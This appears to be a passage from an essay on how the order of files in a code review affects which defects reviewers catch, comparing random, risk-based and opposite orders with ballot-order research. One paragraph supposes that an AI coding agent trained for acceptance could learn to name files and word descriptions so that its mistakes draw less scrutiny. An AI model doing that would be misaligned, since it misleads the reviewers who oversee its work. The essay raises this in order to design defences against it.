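Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter check for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on that work. If a quarter of all work would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has tried this yet. The audit tests whether anyone understands the code, and a reviewer can do the same on a smaller scale by asking the author to explain the most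 important file.

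## Whether file order can be made neutral

Rahman and colleagues argue against treating alphabetical order as a "neutral interface default" because it can shape which files get attention, even though nobody chose it to favour a particular file. Their data on later fixes show only a weak association, but the experiment on file position supports the general point, and any other order would still put some file last.

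Whether another order could be neutral depends on what people want from it. They might want one of these properties:

- Independence from the author: the person or AI that wrote the change cannot influence which file comes first.
- Equal scrutiny: reviewers have the same expected detection rate in every file.
- Least harm: the expected damage from the defects that reviewers miss is as low as possible.

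An order can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a tool listed files by the date they were added to the project, an author could hardly influence the order. But new files would always come last and get the least scrutiny, even though new code tends to contain more defects.

If every file is equally risky, all orders cause the same expected harm, and a random order has all three properties. If the risks differ, the order that causes the least harm puts the riskiest files first, so it can't also give the files equal scrutiny. Somebody must also judge the risks, and the author may be able to influence that judgement.

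### Fixed and random orders

In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, participants found 56.6% of defects in first files and 39.6% of defects in last files, counting both defects together. The gap of 17 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points. As an illustration, the calculations below apply these rates to two files, one in each position. Real lists also have middle positions, for which the experiment gives no rates.

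A fixed order never gives equal scrutiny, because one file gets the higher rate in every review. If the tool shuffles the two files, each has an even chance of either position, and its expected detection rate is:

0.5 × 56.6% + 0.5 × 39.6% = 48.1%

Researchers who study search results and recommendations use a similar idea. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines an item's exposure as the average attention it would receive over all the positions where it might appear. By this measure, a random order gives both files the same exposure.

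Any single review is still unequal, because after the draw one file has a rate of 56.6% and the other 39.6%. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, make the same point about sites that rank people, such as drivers or job seekers. No single ranking can give everybody a fair share of attention, so they spread attention over a series of rankings, and a driver near the bottom today can be near the top tomorrow. That works for drivers because their income adds up over time, but it doesn't work for code. If a reviewer misses a defect in `Invoice.java` in March, putting that file first in April doesn't help much, because the April diff shows different lines.

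Randomizing the file order doesn't help reviewers find more defects overall, unless the defects tend to be in the files that would otherwise come last.

### When a defect in one file does more harm

Suppose both files contain a defect, and the one in `Invoice.java` would do three times as much harm as the one in a help page. If we count the harm as 3 and 1, the file order determines how much of the total of 4 the reviewer can expect to prevent.

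| Order | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice first | 3 × 0.566 + 0.396 = 2.09 | 1.91 |
| Random | 4 × 0.481 = 1.92 | 2.08 |
| Invoice last | 3 × 0.396 + 0.566 = 1.75 | 2.25 |

Putting the invoice first reduces the harm from missed defects by about 8% compared with a random order, but the help page then has the lower detection rate in every review.

To beat a random order in this example, the tool only has to identify the riskier file more than half the time. If it is right 70% of the time, the expected harm prevented is 1.99.

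The riskiest file isn't always the best one to put first, because some defects are easy to find in any position. In the experiment, being in the first file raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points for the corner-case defect and by 9 for the missing `break`. The experiment can't establish that these are the true effects, but if they are, the file with the corner-case defect should come first even if the missing `break` does twice as much harm, since 25 is more than 2 × 9.

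A review tool could compromise between a neutral order and a risk-based one by sorting files into a few levels of risk and shuffling them within each level. This would keep most of the benefit of a risk-based order, and the change's author couldn't predict which of several equally risky files would come first. The lowest level could hold what Fregnan and colleagues call "arid files", which need little scrutiny and which they suggest putting last. Biega and colleagues similarly let their system reorder a ranking to make it fairer, but only as long as its quality stays above a set minimum. At the strictest setting, only items of equal relevance can swap places.

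### Two reviewers with opposite orders

If two people review a change, the tool can give them opposite orders. The earlier formula for independent reviewers gives the chance that at least one of them finds a defect:

Opposite orders, either file: 1 − (1 − 0.566) × (1 − 0.396) = 73.8%

Same order, first file: 1 − (1 − 0.566)² = 81.2%

Same order, last file: 1 − (1 − 0.396)² = 63.5%

If two reviewers read the two files in opposite orders, both files get equal scrutiny within a single review, even if the author chose the original order. The reviewers also find slightly more defects on average, 73.8% against 72.4%, because a second reading finds more in a file that the first reviewer read less carefully.

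Giving the files equal scrutiny still conflicts with minimizing harm. If the invoice defect counts as 3 units of harm, two reviewers who both start with the invoice prevent an expected 3.07 units, while two who read the files in opposite orders prevent 2.95. At these detection rates, both reviewers should start with the same file if a defect there would do more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a defect in the other file.

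In longer lists, the result depends on how the detection rate falls between the first file and the last. If it falls evenly over five files, opposite orders give every file a detection rate between 73.1% and 73.8%. If it drops after the first file and then stays level, opposite orders give the first and last files a rate of 73.8% and the three middle files a rate of 63.5%.

The gain could be much larger when a change is too long for any reviewer to finish. In the earlier model, a reviewer with an hour for 30 files gets through six. Two reviewers who both start at the top would find 5.2 of the 30 defects between them. If one started at the bottom, they would find 7.6.

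All these figures are probably too high, because reviewers aren't fully independent. Two people may overlook the same difficult defect, and the first reviewer's comments may influence the second. A second reviewer also doubles the reading time, but teams that already assign two people can try opposite orders with almost no extra effort.

### An author who can predict the order

Most authors want reviewers to find their mistakes. A few might benefit if a defect gets through, such as an outside contributor who wants secret access to a system. An author rewarded for each merged change could also benefit, because a reported defect delays the merge.

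Suppose such an author knows the order in advance and can put the defect in either file. The author would sensibly choose the file that reviewers read less carefully, so a known fixed order guarantees a detection rate of only 39.6%, although its average is 48.1%. If the tool draws a random order after the author submits the change, the rate is 48.1% whichever file the author chose. With one reviewer and these two rates, no method of ordering can guarantee more, because if one file were more likely to come first, the author would put the defect in the other.

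The protection is limited, since a reviewer would still miss the defect 51.9% of the time, down from 60.4%. Two independent reviewers reading the files in opposite orders would both miss it 26.2% of the time.

A predictable file order can help reviewers. If an author can do serious damage only in the payment code, a tool that always lists payment code first gives reviewers a 56.6% chance of finding the defect there, which is higher than with a random order. Predictability becomes a weakness when the author can do the same damage from a file that the tool classifies as harmless.

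An author has some control over the order of an alphabetical list because they name any new files. An AI agent that creates files also names them, and it usually writes the description of the change, so it also influences an order based on similarity to the description. If a company trained an agent to write changes that reviewers accept, the training might favour names and descriptions that draw less scrutiny to the agent's mistakes, even if the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone. This risk is hypothetical, and the studies of agent-written pull requests described earlier didn't test for it. Drawing the order at random after submission would remove the influence of names.

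### Who sets the order

| Who or what decides | How the author can influence it | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Directly | The author's interests and blind spots |
| The tool, by a fixed rule | By changing what the rule measures, such as names or change size | The same kinds of file come late in every review |
| The reviewer | Through the description and comments on the code | The reviewer's habits and preferences |
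| Chance, after submission | Not at all | None on average, but some files still come late in each review |

The author often knows best which part of a change was difficult, and that knowledge is lost if the author has no say in the file order. A hint in the description is probably the easiest way for an honest author to draw attention to a risky file. But an author with something to gain could use a hint to draw attention away from a defect, so hints are most useful where the team has other reasons to trust the author.

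Another suggestion is to let reviewers choose the order themselves. This helps people who know the code, but some reviewers like to start with whatever looks easiest, which leaves the difficult files for when they have the least time and attention. A comfortable order may therefore do more harm than the default.

A tool's rule for ordering files is easier to examine than a person's habits, because anyone can run it on past changes and see which files it puts last. But a poor rule creates the same weakness in every project that uses the tool.

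### Random order on election ballots

Election officials have used random order for decades to deal with a similar problem. Until 1975, California listed the incumbent first on the ballot in most statewide elections. That year the state's Supreme Court struck down this rule, along with alphabetical order, because both denied candidates equal treatment. Ho and Imai (2008) describe the lottery that replaced them in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Officials put each letter of the alphabet in an opaque capsule, shake the container, draw the letters one by one, and sort candidates' names by the resulting alphabet.

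The draw takes place after almost all candidates have registered, so nobody can choose a name or a race to suit the order. A review tool would similarly need to draw the file order only after the author has submitted the change, and keep that order if the author withdraws the same change and resubmits it.

In statewide races, officials also rotate the names. The candidate listed first in one of the state's 80 districts moves to the bottom in the next, and everyone else moves up. In a race with five candidates, each is first in 16 districts. *Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2010) reports that local races have no such rotation. They therefore show the effect of a random draw alone.

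*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) studied 29,076 of these local elections between 1995 and 2021. Candidates whom the lottery placed first received 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more of the vote, after allowing for the number of candidates, and were 4.7 to 5.8 points more likely to win. The lottery gave every candidate the same chance of this advantage, but one candidate still had it in each election. Similarly, shuffling the file list for a single reviewer gives every file the same chance of coming first, but one file still has that advantage.

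Rotating the order of candidates' names across ballots removes most of the advantage of being listed first in a race, because thousands of people vote in each district. A pull request rarely has more than a few reviewers, so showing two reviewers the files in opposite orders is about the closest equivalent.

Random ordering also doesn't benefit everyone equally. Non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being first, while white candidates gained 1.2. Freeder and colleagues think that candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook gain more from being noticed. Similarly, placing a file first may help reviewers find its subtle defects more than its obvious ones.

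Ho and Imai found that ballot position matters most when voters know little. In general elections from 1978 to 2002, being listed first made no detectable difference to Democrats and Republicans. In primaries, where the party label doesn't help because all the candidates on a ballot belong to the same party, being first gained candidates of either party about two percentage points. Ho and Imai explain this with a model in which voters read down the list and stop when another name no longer seems worth the effort. A reviewer who runs out of time also stops partway down a list, but unlike a voter, who only has to choose among the names, the reviewer should check every file.

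Their work also shows a risk of rotating the order in a fixed pattern. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush did more than nine points better in the Californian districts that listed him first than in those that listed him last. But the districts that listed him first also had more registered Republicans, which explains the difference. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places, the gap shrank to about one point. A review tool should therefore randomize the file order separately for each pull request. If it reversed the list every second time, the pattern might coincide with something else, such as a team's release schedule.

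Randomising the order doesn't make people read more carefully. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* covers 2022 elections in which people ranked candidates instead of choosing one. Some voters appeared to fill in the ballot in a visual pattern, such as straight down the list, which can influence a result even if the names are in fully random order. Similarly, a reviewer who skims every file will miss defects whatever order the files are in.

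Random order would also let software teams measure the position effect. If a company shuffled the files in some of its pull requests, a file's position in those would no longer depend on its name. The model by Fregnan and colleagues suggests that, for ordinary code in a five-file change with one commenter, the first file has a 10.5% chance of receiving a comment and the last file has an 8.2% chance. If those were the true chances, about 2,500 files in each position would give an 80% chance of a significant result. A large company could collect that many quickly, although comments would still be an imperfect sign of detection.

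### Keeping related files together

Shuffling the files makes a change harder to follow. Two related files are next to each other only 20% of the time in a random list of ten files, and 7% of the time in a list of 30. Reviewers would have to search for the code that calls a method, and delocalised defects would probably become harder to find. Alphabetical order at least keeps files from the same folder together.

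Nobody has measured how many defects reviewers would miss because of this, but the earlier figures can be used to estimate how small the loss would have to be for shuffling to help. Suppose that shuffling lowers the detection rate in every file by two points. If defects are spread evenly over the list, the team loses two points overall. If an author deliberately puts a defect in the last file, shuffling raises the chance of finding it by a net 6.5 points (8.5 minus the two lost). Shuffling would therefore raise the overall detection rate only if at least about a quarter of all defects were placed this way. Hardly any team has that many from its own developers, though a project that accepts changes from strangers might reasonably worry more about a few deliberate defects than about the average detection rate.

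A tool could reduce the loss by shuffling groups of related files. Suppose `Invoice.java` and `Receipt.java` both use `Discount.java`, and a help page is unrelated. The tool keeps the three Java files together in the order Discount, Invoice, Receipt, and randomly puts the help page before or after them. Discount is then first or second, and Receipt is third or last. If the detection rate falls evenly from 56.6% for the first file to 39.6% for the last, the expected rates are 53.8% for Discount, 48.1% for Invoice and the help page, and 42.4% for Receipt.

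The tool can correct this by also reversing the order within the group half the time, which brings all four files to 48.1%. Reviewers would then sometimes see the calling code before the method it calls, but many developers prefer that order. The rates are equal only if detection falls evenly from each file to the next. If it drops after the first file and then stays level, Invoice has a lower rate than the others because it is never first.

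Grouping related files gives the author back a little influence, because the author's code determines which files are related. But the author can't control where a group appears in the list, and can change the groups only by changing how the program works.

### Showing which files reviewers opened

A tool can also leave the order alone and show how far the review got. Rahman and colleagues propose marking each file as opened, reviewed, commented on or untouched. They also suggest a heatmap of where attention went and a warning before approval if comments are concentrated in a few files. GitHub and Gerrit already let reviewers mark files as done, but that depends on reviewers remembering to do it and being honest.

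Such indicators would help most with long changes, where some files may never have been on the screen. A reviewer who sees "24 of 30 files not opened" has a clear reason not to approve yet. The indicators would do little about fading attention. In the experiment on file position, participants found fewer defects in the last file, even though an indicator would normally have shown it as opened. Recording the time spent on each file would be more informative.

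Warnings about comments could lead reviewers to write pointless remarks on correct files. If managers judged reviewers by the figures, they would also learn to scroll through every file. Fregnan and colleagues suggest warning reviewers about the effect of file position, but neither they nor Rahman and colleagues tested whether such features help people find more defects.

The record of opened files may be most useful to the next reviewer, who could start with the files the first one didn't open. With two reviewers and 30 files, this would work as well as showing them the files in opposite orders if the first reviewer read from the top, and better if the first reviewer jumped around the list.
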